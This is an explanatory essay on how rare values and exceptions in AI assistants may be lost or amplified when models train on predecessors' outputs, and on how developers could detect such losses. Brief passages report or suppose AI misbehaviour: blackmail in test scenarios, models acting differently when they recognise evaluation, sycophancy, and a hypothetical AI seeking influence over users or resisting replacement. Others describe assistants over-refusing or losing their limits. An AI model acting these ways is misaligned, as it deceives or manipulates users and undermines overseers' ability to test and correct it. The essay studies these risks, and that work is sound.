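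Developers may also overlook the loss of variety. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an undated overview on gwern.net, notes that preference training often greatly improves a model's typical answer, while the loss is visible only across many outputs.

### The stage at which values are set

Preference training may narrow what a model says without changing its values much. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through training after the base-model stage. At regular points they asked each model 550 questions, five times each, on 11 contested topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed, and its labels matched those of human checkers on 92% of a sample of 100.

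Ordinary finetuning quickly set most of the models' values. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama was trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training. The same model became more supportive of immigration when trained on Alpaca, a set of model-written instructions and answers. The difference came from the data, since 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Neither dataset's creators intended to teach opinions about immigration.

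The researchers report that preference training on two popular datasets then changed these positions only a little. Most shifts were around 0.1, but the shift toward support on climate change was 0.27, which is more than a little. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly took similar positions and differed in length, tone or style. A judge working from such pairs would treat the remark about small lies as a matter of style, keeping it only if it made the answer read better.

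To test stronger signals, the researchers had a model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. Training with DPO, described earlier, to prefer the supportive answers raised the probability of support on immigration by 0.53. SimPO, a variant that stops widening the preferred answer's lead once it reaches a set margin, raised it by 0.15. PPO, which penalizes departures from the starting model, barely changed it.

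When the researchers reversed the labels and preferred opposition, which the model seldom expressed, DPO moved the model only partway toward it. They attribute this to DPO pushing hardest on answers that were already likely under the starting model. If so, DPO on preference pairs is poorly suited to reviving a rare value. Selecting the examples for the next student's ordinary finetuning looks more promising, because these models acquired their positions at that stage.

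The study measured attitudes on prominent public questions. It is unknown whether its findings also hold for a consideration that appears in one answer out of a hundred.

### A judge with written criteria

Selection can also make a rare response more common, by the same arithmetic that removes a disfavored one. If a developer writes criteria for what a good answer about small lies should consider and has a judge apply them, the remark can go from 1% of answers to nearly half in three generations, far above its original frequency. No other mechanism considered so far reliably makes a rare value more common. Drift leaves the average frequency unchanged, and original data at best does the same.

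The airplane, eigenvalue and labeled-opinion experiments support this indirectly, but nobody appears to have tested a judge with written criteria on a value as rare as the ones discussed here.

Such a judge can only choose among the answers it gets. If a model gives a particular response 1% of the time, about 96% of prompts will have no example of it among four candidates, and about 37% will have none among 100. Selection cannot restore a response that has disappeared completely. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this limit by having a model rewrite answers to fit a written document, because rewriting can add what none of the candidates contained.

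Selection also amplifies mistakes that resemble the value. Suppose the criteria require only that the assistant protect people, and the assistant wrongly reveals an ordinary confidence in 1% of cases. If the judge treats each disclosure as protective, selection would raise that error rate to 47% in three generations, by the same calculation that shows selection preserving the remark. The criteria have to describe when to keep a confidence as carefully as when to break one, and the judge has to see both kinds of conversation.

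Even if a judge understands the remark about small lies, always preferring it won't keep it at 1%. After five generations, the assistant would make the remark to nearly everyone who asked about a white lie. A better criterion would specify when the remark is appropriate, for example when someone mentions that they tell such lies all the time. The remark would then be the usual response to a narrower situation, and a developer could protect it by including that situation among the prompts.

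## What developers pass on to new models and whether tests would notice a loss

The imaginary developer of the family assistant could keep the original conversations, add prompts about children at risk and write criteria for a judge. It is harder to find out what real developers do, because most treat their training data as a trade secret. But since August 2025, the European Union has required companies that release general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the training data on a standard form. These summaries and the reports that companies issue with each model confirm that several of the largest developers train new models on earlier models' outputs, but the form doesn't require companies to state how much of the data those outputs make up.

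### Which models write the data

The most specific account of a model's ancestry is OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). To train Astra, OpenAI generated synthetic text, images, audio and video with its own models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It also used specialized models, some from other companies, to write examples where data was scarce, for purposes such as reasoning, coding and safety. OpenAI states that Astra is not a modified or finetuned version of an earlier model, so it could have acquired earlier models' behaviors only through training, not by inheriting their weights.

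That process may include more than text. In *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI called Astra its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. Axios doesn't explain what the supervision involved. If the supervising models scored Astra's answers, their preferences shaped it as a judge's would.

Anthropic is less specific. The form has a question about which models generated the synthetic data, but Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 names only broad types, such as large language models. The company adds that some of the data came from Anthropic models that are not on the market, which outsiders therefore cannot test, and that it may use data from its employees' work with internal-only versions.

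Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes Gemini 3 Pro as a new model on which every later model in its family builds. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* describes the smaller Flash as "based on" Pro. This could mean that Flash started from Pro's weights, that it trained on Pro's outputs, or both. The difference affects whether Flash could inherit a habit that Pro no longer shows. In the *Google Transparency Report*, part of a Stanford CRFM project that scores developers on openness, Google states that it uses models to generate new training data and that people do not create any.

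Some smaller companies disclose that they use distillation but give few details. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), for example, lists datasets "generated using synthetic distilled data" without describing the teacher model.

Reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before it answers, are probably another large source. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay from the research organization Forethought, describes how companies run a model on problems with checkable answers, keep the successful attempts and mix them into the training of later models. It argues that these traces can pass on behavior even though the companies selected them only for being correct. The essay doesn't cite developers' own documents for the practice, so its account is an informed description rather than a disclosure by developers.

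### What the summaries leave out

Maynard notes in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that a company that used a source once ticks the same box on the EU form as one that used little else. Nobody audits the answers. For text, the form offers three size ranges, and Astra and Opus 5 both fall in the highest, above 10 trillion tokens. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the broad ranges as a compromise to protect trade secrets. California has its own disclosure law, but PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's filings under it list categories of data, including synthetic data, and no specific datasets.

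Readers can't trace a model's lineage far through these documents. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by a research group in Ireland, lists 80 summaries and 46 more models that appear to need one but have none. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 among the models that wrote data for Astra, but AIAL found a summary for only one of GPT-5.6's three versions. AIAL gives the Astra summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the Opus 5 summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

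For rare values, the most serious gap is that neither company discloses in its summary whether it keeps the example conversations that shaped an earlier assistant's character. Those conversations are the original data for something like the child-at-risk exception. Both companies disclose that they train on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and on pages they collected themselves, in OpenAI's case going back to 2013, so they clearly still use human text. User conversations could supply new examples, since both companies train on some of them, subject to users' settings or permission. But OpenAI also filters its training data to reduce personal information, and that filter may remove a conversation about a named child in danger.

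### How real training differs from the collapse experiments

| | Typical collapse experiment | What developers disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the data | The latest model only | Several earlier models, along with web, partner and commissioned human data |
| Amount of text per round | Thousands to millions of passages | More than 10 trillion tokens, synthetic share unknown |
| Starting weights | The same small pretrained model | A new model for major versions, with smaller ones built on it |
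| Selection | Often none | Filtering for quality and safety |
| Source of the model's character | The predecessor's outputs | At Anthropic, a written document as well |

Most of these differences make total collapse unlikely, but their effect on rare behaviors is less clear. Having several teachers makes it less likely that a behavior is lost by chance. If three earlier models each had an independent 65% chance of having lost the exception, the chance that all three had lost it would be 27%. But GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are successive models from one company and probably share many of their losses. A bias toward simple rules, or a judge who marks down the exception, would affect all three alike.

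The best public evidence on how much synthetic text suits pretraining is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), by a team largely at Meta. The team trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters, using a 7-billion-parameter model to either rewrite web pages or write new textbook chapters from keywords. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Models trained on two-thirds textbook chapters did worse than those trained on web text alone, a pattern the researchers compare to model collapse. The study covers a single generation and measures average error, so it can't show what happens to rare items over time. It suggests that a developer who only wants a capable model has good reason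 to keep most of the human text.

As with fixed prompts, the model doesn't choose the subject when it rewrites a web page, so unusual situations described on the web stay in the data. The rewritten text still reflects the model's habits, however. In a research agenda on AI systems that help train their successors, Quintin Pope and two colleagues warn that a model asked to improve its own training text may reduce many styles to the few it rates as good writing. If it also removes passages it judges implausible, its biases could grow with each round.

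The same agenda describes a common remedy for forgetting, which is to mix a few old examples into the new training data. In one study it cites, researchers at Meta kept a model's performance on earlier tasks almost intact by including 1% of the old data. That would do little for the family assistant, because a random 1% of its original 50,000 conversations would include a child-at-risk case only about once in 40 attempts.

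The ten generations imagined for the assistant are also not far off. OpenAI released at least six numbered models from GPT-5.1, whose habits it was investigating in November 2025, to Astra in September 2026. Whether a model was trained on its predecessor's outputs, and so counts as a generation, is known for only a few of them.

### Values taught again from a document

According to its *Transparency Hub*, Anthropic pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5 on a mixture that includes data from other models, then trained it extensively to align its behavior with the values in Claude's constitution. No collapse experiment includes this kind of further training. If a commitment appears in the constitution, each generation can learn it from the same text, so the length of the lineage matters much less.

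This protects only what the document covers, and an earlier model may still influence what the new model learns. In the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude rewrote training answers to fit the constitution. A document might tell the assistant to respect confidences and protect the vulnerable without mentioning a child at risk. The rewritten answers would then depend on how the rewriting model combined the two principles. If that model had lost the exception for a child at risk, it could apply the document without restoring the exception.

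Developers' documents also change. Forethought's essay quotes Anthropic's statement that its constitution will probably change in important ways, and OpenAI's that its equivalent, the Model Spec, looks no more than three months ahead. The essay's main concern is that early choices about behavior will persist into much more capable models, through synthetic data and through companies' reluctance to revise a standard that has worked. But it tentatively adds that easily noticed, well-defined behaviors should be simple to override with new training data, while abstract attitudes would be harder to change. The child-at-risk exception is well defined, so by this argument it is among the behaviors least likely to persist on their own.

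Successive models can also respond differently to the same kind of document. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports several behaviors that Anthropic had not seen in earlier models. For example, Sonnet 5 was the first to criticize the constitution's rule that it must follow certain absolute prohibitions even when it considers them unethical. Anthropic evidently compares each model with its predecessors, at least on the questions it has thought to ask.

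### The goblins in ChatGPT

The best-documented case of a habit passing from one commercial model to the next involves a trivial habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors.

After users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI began checking its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across the word "goblin" a few times asked the team to include it. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming at the time.

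The numbers rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a source. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for answers that score well. In 76.2% of the datasets checked, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to favor answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problem without either word.

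That explained the goblins in answers given under the Nerdy instructions, but mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without those instructions, when the reward did not apply. According to OpenAI, some rewarded answers contained the habit, the model produced it more often, and the company then finetuned on the model's outputs, which reinforced it. A search of GPT-5.5's finetuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further checks found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 launched without any Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

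How much the reused outputs contributed is uncertain. OpenAI reports no comparison model trained without them, and GPT-5.5 began training before the company had identified the faulty reward, so the reward may have affected the model directly. Still, OpenAI itself reports, with figures, that its models' outputs carried a quirk into a successor's training data.

The goblins were easier to find than a lost value would be, because a word can be counted and people notice something strange that keeps appearing. Even so, no test score fell. Employees and users reported the problem, and the full explanation came months after the first signs. If an assistant stopped mentioning what small lies do to the person who tells them, users would see nothing odd to report.

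Fixing such a problem can also remove good training data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained creature words. It also found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so a filter on "frog" would have removed mainly good examples. Similarly, a developer who finds that the family assistant sometimes reveals ordinary confidences might delete every training conversation in which it reveals one. That would also delete the examples of the child-at-risk exception.

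In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, and acknowledged that it had not caught the problem before launch. The fault came from new training and was not an inherited habit, but it shows that a model can change noticeably in everyday use and still pass the checks before release.

### How many tests it takes to see a loss

A developer can look for a loss by putting the same questions to an old model and a new one. A count of zero is the easiest result to misread, because a test can miss a rare response just as a training sample can miss a rare item. A response that occurs 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 300 answers, so its absence from 300 answers rules out only rates above roughly 1%. The remark about small lies began at 1%, so if it were missing from 300 answers, its frequency might have dropped only slightly. To show that something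 happens less than once in 20,000 answers, a developer would need about 60,000 answers without it.

Comparing two rates takes a different calculation. Let $p_1$ be the old model's rate, $p_2$ the new model's and $\bar p$ their average. For a standard test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real change 80% of the time, the number of prompts needed for each model is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

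Detecting a drop from 90% to 70% in how often the assistant alerts an adult when a child is at risk takes 62 test prompts per model. Someone who knows what to ask could do this in an afternoon. But if the developer only reads ordinary conversations, where the situation arises once in 20,000, finding 62 cases takes about 1.2 million conversations from each model.

| Change in the new model | Targeted prompts per model | Ordinary conversations per model |
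|---|---|---|
| Exception falls from 90% to 70% of cases | 62 | 1.2 million |
| Exception falls from 90% to 88% of cases | about 3,800 | about 77 million |
| Remark about small lies falls from 1% to 0.5% of answers | about 4,700 | about 1 million |

The second row matters most for a series of models, each trained on the previous one's outputs. Suppose the exception loses two percentage points per generation, falling from 90% to 70% over ten generations. A developer who compares each model with the previous one, using 62 prompts, has about a 6% chance of detecting any one step, barely above the false-alarm rate. With the same 62 prompts, the developer would probably detect the whole decline by comparing the last model with the first, but this requires keeping the first model, or at least its answers and the exact prompts.

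The figure of 62 prompts also assumes error-free grading, a single commitment under test, and independent prompts. If a grader mislabels one answer in ten, in either direction, a real fall from 90% to 70% appears as a fall from 82% to 66%, and detecting it takes 117 prompts. Testing 40 commitments at once would produce about two false alarms on average, and reducing the chance of any false alarm to 5% takes about 131 prompts per commitment. Sixty-two rewordings of one story about a frightened child would not be independent prompts.

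Even a large test can mislead if it resembles the training too closely. Blockport's *Anthropic*, a secondhand account of that company's research, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on scenarios designed to tempt it, but did worse than later models in situations that looked different from those scenarios. A change of setting can also hide a behavior almost completely, as when Vo and colleagues' tenth-generation students almost never named owls without the system prompt used in their training.

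OpenAI added a similar qualification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after the model's release, noting that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. It also clarified which of its alignment tests it had built only after training, and advised readers to consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a conversation about a child at risk as staged might alert an adult there but fail to do so with a real family.

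### A stable category with a shrinking core

A test that counts responses of the right type can still miss a loss if the category is too broad. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* shows this with image models trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing and accessories. In each round, a new model was trained on 128 examples, a fixed number of them fresh and the rest generated by the previous model. After six rounds, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

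The researchers had added random noise to some of the generated images before reusing them, and they trace the result to two opposite flows. For any category, the change that the noise causes is

$$\text{change in share} = \text{share moving in} - \text{share moving out}$$

Noise pushed some pictures of common items across the loose boundary of the "bag" category and scattered typical bags away from its center. The total number of pictures classed as bags did not fall much because poor examples replaced good ones.

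Something similar could happen to the family assistant. The first assistant might alert an adult when a child is in danger, and the tenth generation when a child has hidden a school report or broken a window. If both sent 5 alerts per 100,000 conversations, a count of all alerts would not show the change. Paraphrasing and students' own errors could cause it, as noise does in pictures, though nobody has shown that they affect conversations in this way. To detect the change, the developer would have to count alerts in serious and trivial cases separately.

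### Forecasting ten generations from one

The same study offers a cheaper way to estimate the risk than running a full lineage many times. It defines failure as the core's share falling below half of its original level after six rounds. The researchers train many models for a single generation on pools with different numbers of core examples, and record how much of the core each model then produces. Next, they calculate how many core examples the following pool will contain. Leaving out the noise, that number is

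$$K_{t+1} \sim \text{Binomial}(m, q) + \text{Binomial}(s, g_t)$$

where $m$ is the number of fresh examples, $q$ the core's true frequency, $s$ the number of generated examples and $g_t$ the frequency with which the latest model produces the core. The measured responses give a probability for each $g_t$, the formula gives the next count, and repeating the two steps yields a forecast for the sixth round.

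The researchers fixed their forecasts before running the full chains. For nine of ten types of model trained on simple two-dimensional data, the average error was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points. On the clothing images it was 3.1 points, compared with 10.8 for a forecast that assumed every model copies the proportions in its data. So on those images, the copying assumption behind the drift calculation gave clearly worse forecasts than measuring what models do with a few examples.

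A version for the family assistant would begin with single-generation tests. Suppose, using invented figures, these showed that a student learns the exception half the time from one example, 80% of the time from two and 95% of the time from three or more. If users supply the prompts and there are 2.5 cases per round on average, the exception has a 74% chance of surviving one round and a 5% chance of surviving ten. If one example were always enough, as the earlier calculation assumed, its chance of surviving ten rounds would be 42%. A developer could find out which figure is closer with a few short experiments.

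The method depends on each generation responding to data in the same way. It failed for the tenth type of model, whose response changed over the rounds, and the average error was 16 points. The same problem could arise in a lineage that carries its weights forward or one that gives each generation a new, larger base model. The largest tests used tiny pools and images, so the method has yet to be shown to work on language.

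### The experiment that is missing

No one has yet run the direct test, which would follow planted exceptions through successive generations of language models. Pope's agenda proposed tracking changes in behavior and values over repeated self-training, but it outlined a research program, not this experiment.

A useful version could begin with an assistant trained on 40 ordinary rules, each with one exception. The situations that call for an exception would come up at five different frequencies, from one to a hundred cases per 50,000 conversations, with eight exceptions at each frequency. Half of the training examples would give a reason for the exception and half would only show it. Roe and colleagues found that planting a trait with few examples is unreliable, so the researchers would first have to confirm that the starting assistant makes each exception in about 90% of the cases that call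 for it.

They would then train ten generations under several recipes. The recipes would vary in whether the previous model or outside users write the prompts, whether the original conversations are included, whether a judge is used, and whether each generation starts from the same base model or a new one. A comparison lineage would train on the first assistant's conversations in every round, to separate the effects of inheritance from those of repeated finetuning. Another would start from an assistant that never had the exceptions, to show what the base model does by itself.

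Each generation would answer 62 prompts for every exception and 62 similar prompts in which the ordinary rule should hold. It would answer each prompt with the system prompt used in training, with a different one and with none. That makes 14,880 answers per model, a modest number by current standards. People would have to check a sample of the grading, and every generation would be compared with the first assistant.

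The results would separate the competing explanations fairly well. If losses depended only on the number of examples, sampling would explain them. If exceptions vanished despite 25 examples per round, especially exceptions to which the base model assigns low probability, that would suggest that training favors simple rules. If the exceptions that survived rounds without any examples were mostly those with stated reasons, the students would have been reconstructing them from the rest of what they learned. And if keeping the original conversations prevented nearly every loss, developers could use that remedy without knowing which values are at risk.

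The people who run the training should not see the full list of 40 exceptions. If they do, they can hardly avoid choosing prompts, filters and judging criteria that favor those exceptions, and values that nobody has listed never get that protection. Someone else could show them 20 of the exceptions and keep the other 20 secret until the tenth generation.

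## Which values remain when exceptions are lost

Suppose someone ran that experiment and most of the 40 exceptions had disappeared by the tenth generation. The assistant would still have its 40 rules, and most of its conversations would change little. One argument is that the result would be worse than a cruder assistant, because repeated compression removes whatever is specific and leaves a few simple goals that the model applies far beyond the situations in which it learned them. The main reply is that a chain of learners returns to what its learners already favor, and a base model trained on human writing has learned many of people's exceptions along with their rules.

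### From many values to one

In *Value systematization* (2023), AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how an agent's narrow values might broaden through systematization, which he defines as learning to represent earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones.

Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare. A person may start with many separate moral feelings, including a strong attachment to honesty for its own sake. If she comes to see them all as concern for welfare, she values honesty only as a means to that end and starts lying whenever a lie would increase welfare. Ngo also imagines an AI model that has learned to form emotional bonds with users and to appear trustworthy. It might come to represent both as ways of gaining influence over people.

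Ngo thinks two pressures determine how far this goes. Simplicity favors one value that covers many cases, while what he calls conservatism favors keeping existing values and goals. One source of conservatism is that training changes a network in small steps, so its values shift slowly. Ngo is writing about a single model, but in a lineage where each student starts from a fresh base model, only the teacher's text ties the student to the teacher's values. Rare exceptions hardly appear in that text. Each new student could therefore adopt a simpler value that fits nearly all of its examples, then pass that value on to the next student through its outputs.

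Simpler values aren't always broader. Ngo also describes value concretization, in which a value becomes narrower. An AI that wants resources may end up wanting only money if money is the only resource in its training. The family assistant might begin with a commitment to protecting the trust between family members. After generations of conversations in which this always meant not repeating what people said, it could lose that commitment and keep only a narrower commitment to not repeating things.

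### A uniform rule is not an unlimited goal

The evidence on regularization shows rules spreading to cases that exceptions used to cover. A speaker who replaces "wrung" with "wringed" applies the "-ed" rule to one more verb, but doesn't talk about the past more often. Similarly, an assistant that loses the child-at-risk exception keeps every confidence it receives. If its goal were instead to maximize the number of confidences kept, it might discourage relatives from talking to one another, or resist being replaced by a model that keeps fewer confidences.

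The two kinds of value have different forms. In a situation $x$, a rule permits a set of actions $A(x)$, while a goal picks whichever action is expected to produce the most of some quantity $V$:

$$\text{rule: } a \in A(x) \qquad\qquad \text{goal: } a = \arg\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}\left[V \mid a', x\right]$$

Losing an exception changes $A(x)$ in a few situations, but it doesn't give the student a $V$. A student could still infer a goal from a rule-following teacher, since the goal and the rule usually lead to the same action in ordinary conversations. The argument therefore needs evidence that the goal is simpler for networks than the rule, and the regularization experiments don't provide it.

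Ngo himself gives reasons for doubt. He thinks a value's simplicity depends on the concepts a model already uses, and notes that a simple value such as total welfare may require complicated planning. He expects early advanced AIs to be more conservative than people, because networks have more capacity and less need to compress. He also agrees that the whole idea is very speculative.

A commenter on the essay objected that an agent that cares about three things has no reason to switch to a single value that would generate all three, because it would still care about the three and the new value would be at most a convenient shortcut. Ngo replied that separate values often don't determine what to do when they conflict, or leave it unclear what counts as lying, and that capable minds will probably notice such gaps and fix them.

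Another commenter pointed out that an agent can resolve a conflict between rules by adding an exception that gives one rule priority in one kind of situation. The child-at-risk exception does this for confidentiality and child safety. If a lineage loses the exception, the conflict returns, and a later model may settle it by following the rule it has practiced most or by using a broader principle. This is the most plausible link between pruning and systematization, but nobody has tested it in a series of models.

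### When the exceptions were the limits

A stronger version of the argument doesn't require the model to gain a new goal. Many exceptions limit a rule to act. Suppose the family assistant is supposed to finish the errands people give it, but not if that means reading someone's private messages, pretending to be a parent on the phone to the school, or spending far more than the errand is worth. Each limit matters only occasionally. If the limits are lost, the assistant still follows the rule to finish errands but has fewer reasons to stop.

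Losses add up quickly when safety depends on keeping every limit. In the earlier calculation with user-supplied prompts, an exception that came up in 1 of 20,000 conversations lasted ten generations in 42% of lineages. If a lineage started with ten such limits and lost them independently, it would keep about four on average and have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of keeping all ten. Even if each limit had a 95% chance of surviving, a lineage would lose at least one 40% of the time.

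The most important limits on an assistant's behavior often apply in common situations. For example, people tell assistants to stop or change course every day. The limits at risk of being lost are those tied to unusual circumstances.

Losing exceptions can also make a model more restrictive, when the rule they belong to forbids something. Suppose an assistant doesn't discuss medication doses, except with a parent whose child has just swallowed some pills. Without the exception, it would refuse that parent too. Losing the child-at-risk exception has a similar effect, since the assistant then does less than it should. A pruned assistant therefore tends to look reckless if its developer wrote its values as instructions with limits, and rigid if they were written as prohibitions with exceptions.

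### Raising the prior from 0.1 to 0.9

The earlier two-hypothesis example gave "rule plus exception" a prior of 0.1, and the lineage settled at 10%. For the child-at-risk exception, "rule plus exception" probably has a higher prior than the rule alone. Human writing is full of teachers, doctors and relatives who keep secrets but speak up when a child is in danger, so a base model may well include the exception by default.

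Suppose its prior is 0.9 instead, with everything else unchanged. A learner still has a 36% chance of seeing no relevant example, but now it usually fills the gap with the exception. If learners pick a hypothesis in proportion to its probability, the chance that a lineage has the exception after $t$ generations is

$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.636^{\,t} \quad \text{or} \quad 0.9 - 0.9 \times 0.636^{\,t}$$

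depending on whether it started with the exception or without it.

| Chance that the lineage has the exception | 1 generation | 2 | 5 | 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with it, learners pick in proportion | 96% | 94% | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| Starts without it, learners pick in proportion | 33% | 54% | 81% | 89% | 90% |
| Starts without it, learners pick the likeliest | 36% | 60% | 90% | 99% | 100% |

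The data and the bottleneck are the same as in the earlier example, so a limited sample makes simple values more likely only if the learners already favor them.

The reply applies only to values that are common in human writing, so anything a developer taught against the base model's habits would tend to disappear. The remark about what small lies do to the person who tells them might be lost this way. A prior of 0.9 also isn't very reassuring when a model needs many limits at once. If ten independent limits each had a 90% chance of being present, all ten would be present only 35% of the time.

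The relevant prior may also differ from what human writing suggests about decent people. Kutasov and colleagues thought that Claude had fallen back on expectations, learned from stories, about how an AI acts in a dramatic situation. A base model could be confident that a good aunt would speak up but much less confident that a household AI would.

### Where chains of language models settle

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, estimated GPT-4's priors without retraining the model. They asked it a question, used the answer to generate the data for the next question, and repeated this for 12 steps in each of 100 chains. To study lifespans, for example, they gave GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live, then drew the next man's age at random between 1 and that answer.

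The chains settled quickly. For questions about how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off, chains that started from four different combinations of strengths reached a stable distribution within seven or eight steps. The results looked much like those of human chains, although Zhu and Griffiths had to compare many of them by eye from published graphs. GPT-4 estimated the lengths of pharaohs' reigns more accurately than people, who tend to overestimate them.

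Zhu and Griffiths's coin experiment bears most directly on rare behaviors. At each step, GPT-4 saw the results of ten flips and estimated how many of the next 100 would be heads. The chains started at 30%, 50% or 70% heads and drifted toward 0 or 100%. Zhu and Griffiths compare this to the human chains that learned names for objects. But when Reali and Griffiths ran human chains with coins, nearly all of them moved back toward an even split. GPT-4 seems to have regularized on this task where people didn't, which is a reason not to assume that a model's prior matches the human one.

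These chains may not reveal a prior in the strict sense, either. Zhu and Griffiths tested whether the distribution they recovered could predict GPT-4's other causal judgments. For causes that produce an effect, the predictions correlated with the judgments at 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a prior that treats all strengths as equally likely. For causes that prevent an effect, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) revisits the coin task and distinguishes between models that sample their answers and models that answer deterministically. The convergence result assumes sampling, so chains of deterministic answers could exaggerate a model's tendency toward certain values, as in the last row of the table above.

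Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, tracked whole texts instead of numbers. A model rephrased, continued or took inspiration from a human-written text, then another copy of the model did the same to the result, and so on for 50 steps. They ran each combination of six models, three tasks and 20 starting texts five times, for a total of 1,800 chains. At each step they scored the text for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

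To find where a chain was heading, they fitted a straight line that predicts the final score $y_{50}$ from the starting score $y_0$:

$$y_{50} = I + s\,y_0, \qquad \text{attractor} = \frac{I}{1-s}, \qquad \text{strength} = 1-s$$

The attractor is the score at which a text would stop changing. If $s$ is 0, every text reaches the attractor whatever its starting score, and if $s$ is close to 1, the final score mostly reflects the starting score. Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text freely and weakest when they had to preserve its meaning. A straight line can represent only one attractor, but the positivity scores of texts from the two Llama models clustered around two values.

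Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and texts quickly lost whatever rudeness they started with. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 but longer with GPT-4o-mini, so these chains didn't all move toward some universal simplest text. One of their strongest tendencies was toward lower toxicity, which developers want.

The researchers compared the base and finetuned versions of two models and found that finetuning moved the attractors for length and difficulty but hardly moved those for toxicity and positivity. They suggest that the developers' choice of pretraining data may already have set the toxicity and positivity attractors. If so, that supports the reply from the prior, because the base model would supply the value by itself.

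A single step could be misleading. When models took inspiration from the previous text, Mistral 7B's first outputs looked less toxic than those of the smaller Llama model, but after nine steps the Llama chains were much less toxic. These are surface properties of text passed between unchanging models, so a chain becoming more polite is weak evidence of whether an exception survives retraining.

Other work suggests that chains return to a model's leanings and also exaggerate them. Guo and colleagues describe a 2024 proof by Ren and others that, if a model learns from its prompt in an approximately Bayesian way, repeatedly using its own outputs steadily amplifies its biases. Guo and colleagues' own chains were less orderly, since the match between form and meaning rose before it fell. They attribute the difference to retraining, which can reorganize a model in ways that prompting can't. *Shaping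 Shared Languages* (2025), a study of people and models developing an artificial language together, argues that what researchers call drift is content gradually coming to suit models' preferences instead of people's.

Some of those preferences come from the network and not from human text. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik in which 300 generations of ten small neural networks learned the meanings of words like "most" and "some". The languages began at random and came to favor monotone meanings, in which adding members can't make the word stop applying. "At least three" is monotone, while "an even number of" is not. The networks had a slight bias toward monotone meanings, which grew as each generation learned from the last.

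A language model's prior therefore mixes habits learned from human text with the network's own tendency toward regular patterns. For the child-at-risk exception, the two may favor opposite outcomes, as they apparently did for "wrung" and "wringed" in Guo and colleagues' chains. When each generation in those chains trained on a tenth as much text, the peak in form and meaning came earlier, in the first or second generation, so a model's own tendencies take over sooner when it has less data.

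### Whether separate lineages end up alike

Base models from different companies have much in common, because many developers draw on the same archive of web pages. If every developer's lineage returned to a similar prior, their assistants would tend toward the same values and the same gaps, but only because each lineage would have similar odds of keeping a given exception. If the long-run probability of keeping it were 90%, two independent lineages would both have the exception or both lack it 82% of the time, and one company's assistant in ten would lack it.

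Lineages can also influence one another directly through published text. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, tested this with pairs and trios of small models for up to 15 generations. In the paired version, one model began with science questions and the other with school mathematics, and both also trained on text from books. In each generation they trained on 12,500 examples, a mix of their original data and text the two models had written. The researchers then measured how similar the models' outputs were in meaning, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

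| Similarity between two Llama models, start → generation 15 | No model-written text | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 0.73 → 0.70 | 0.73 → 0.88 | 0.73 → 0.86 |
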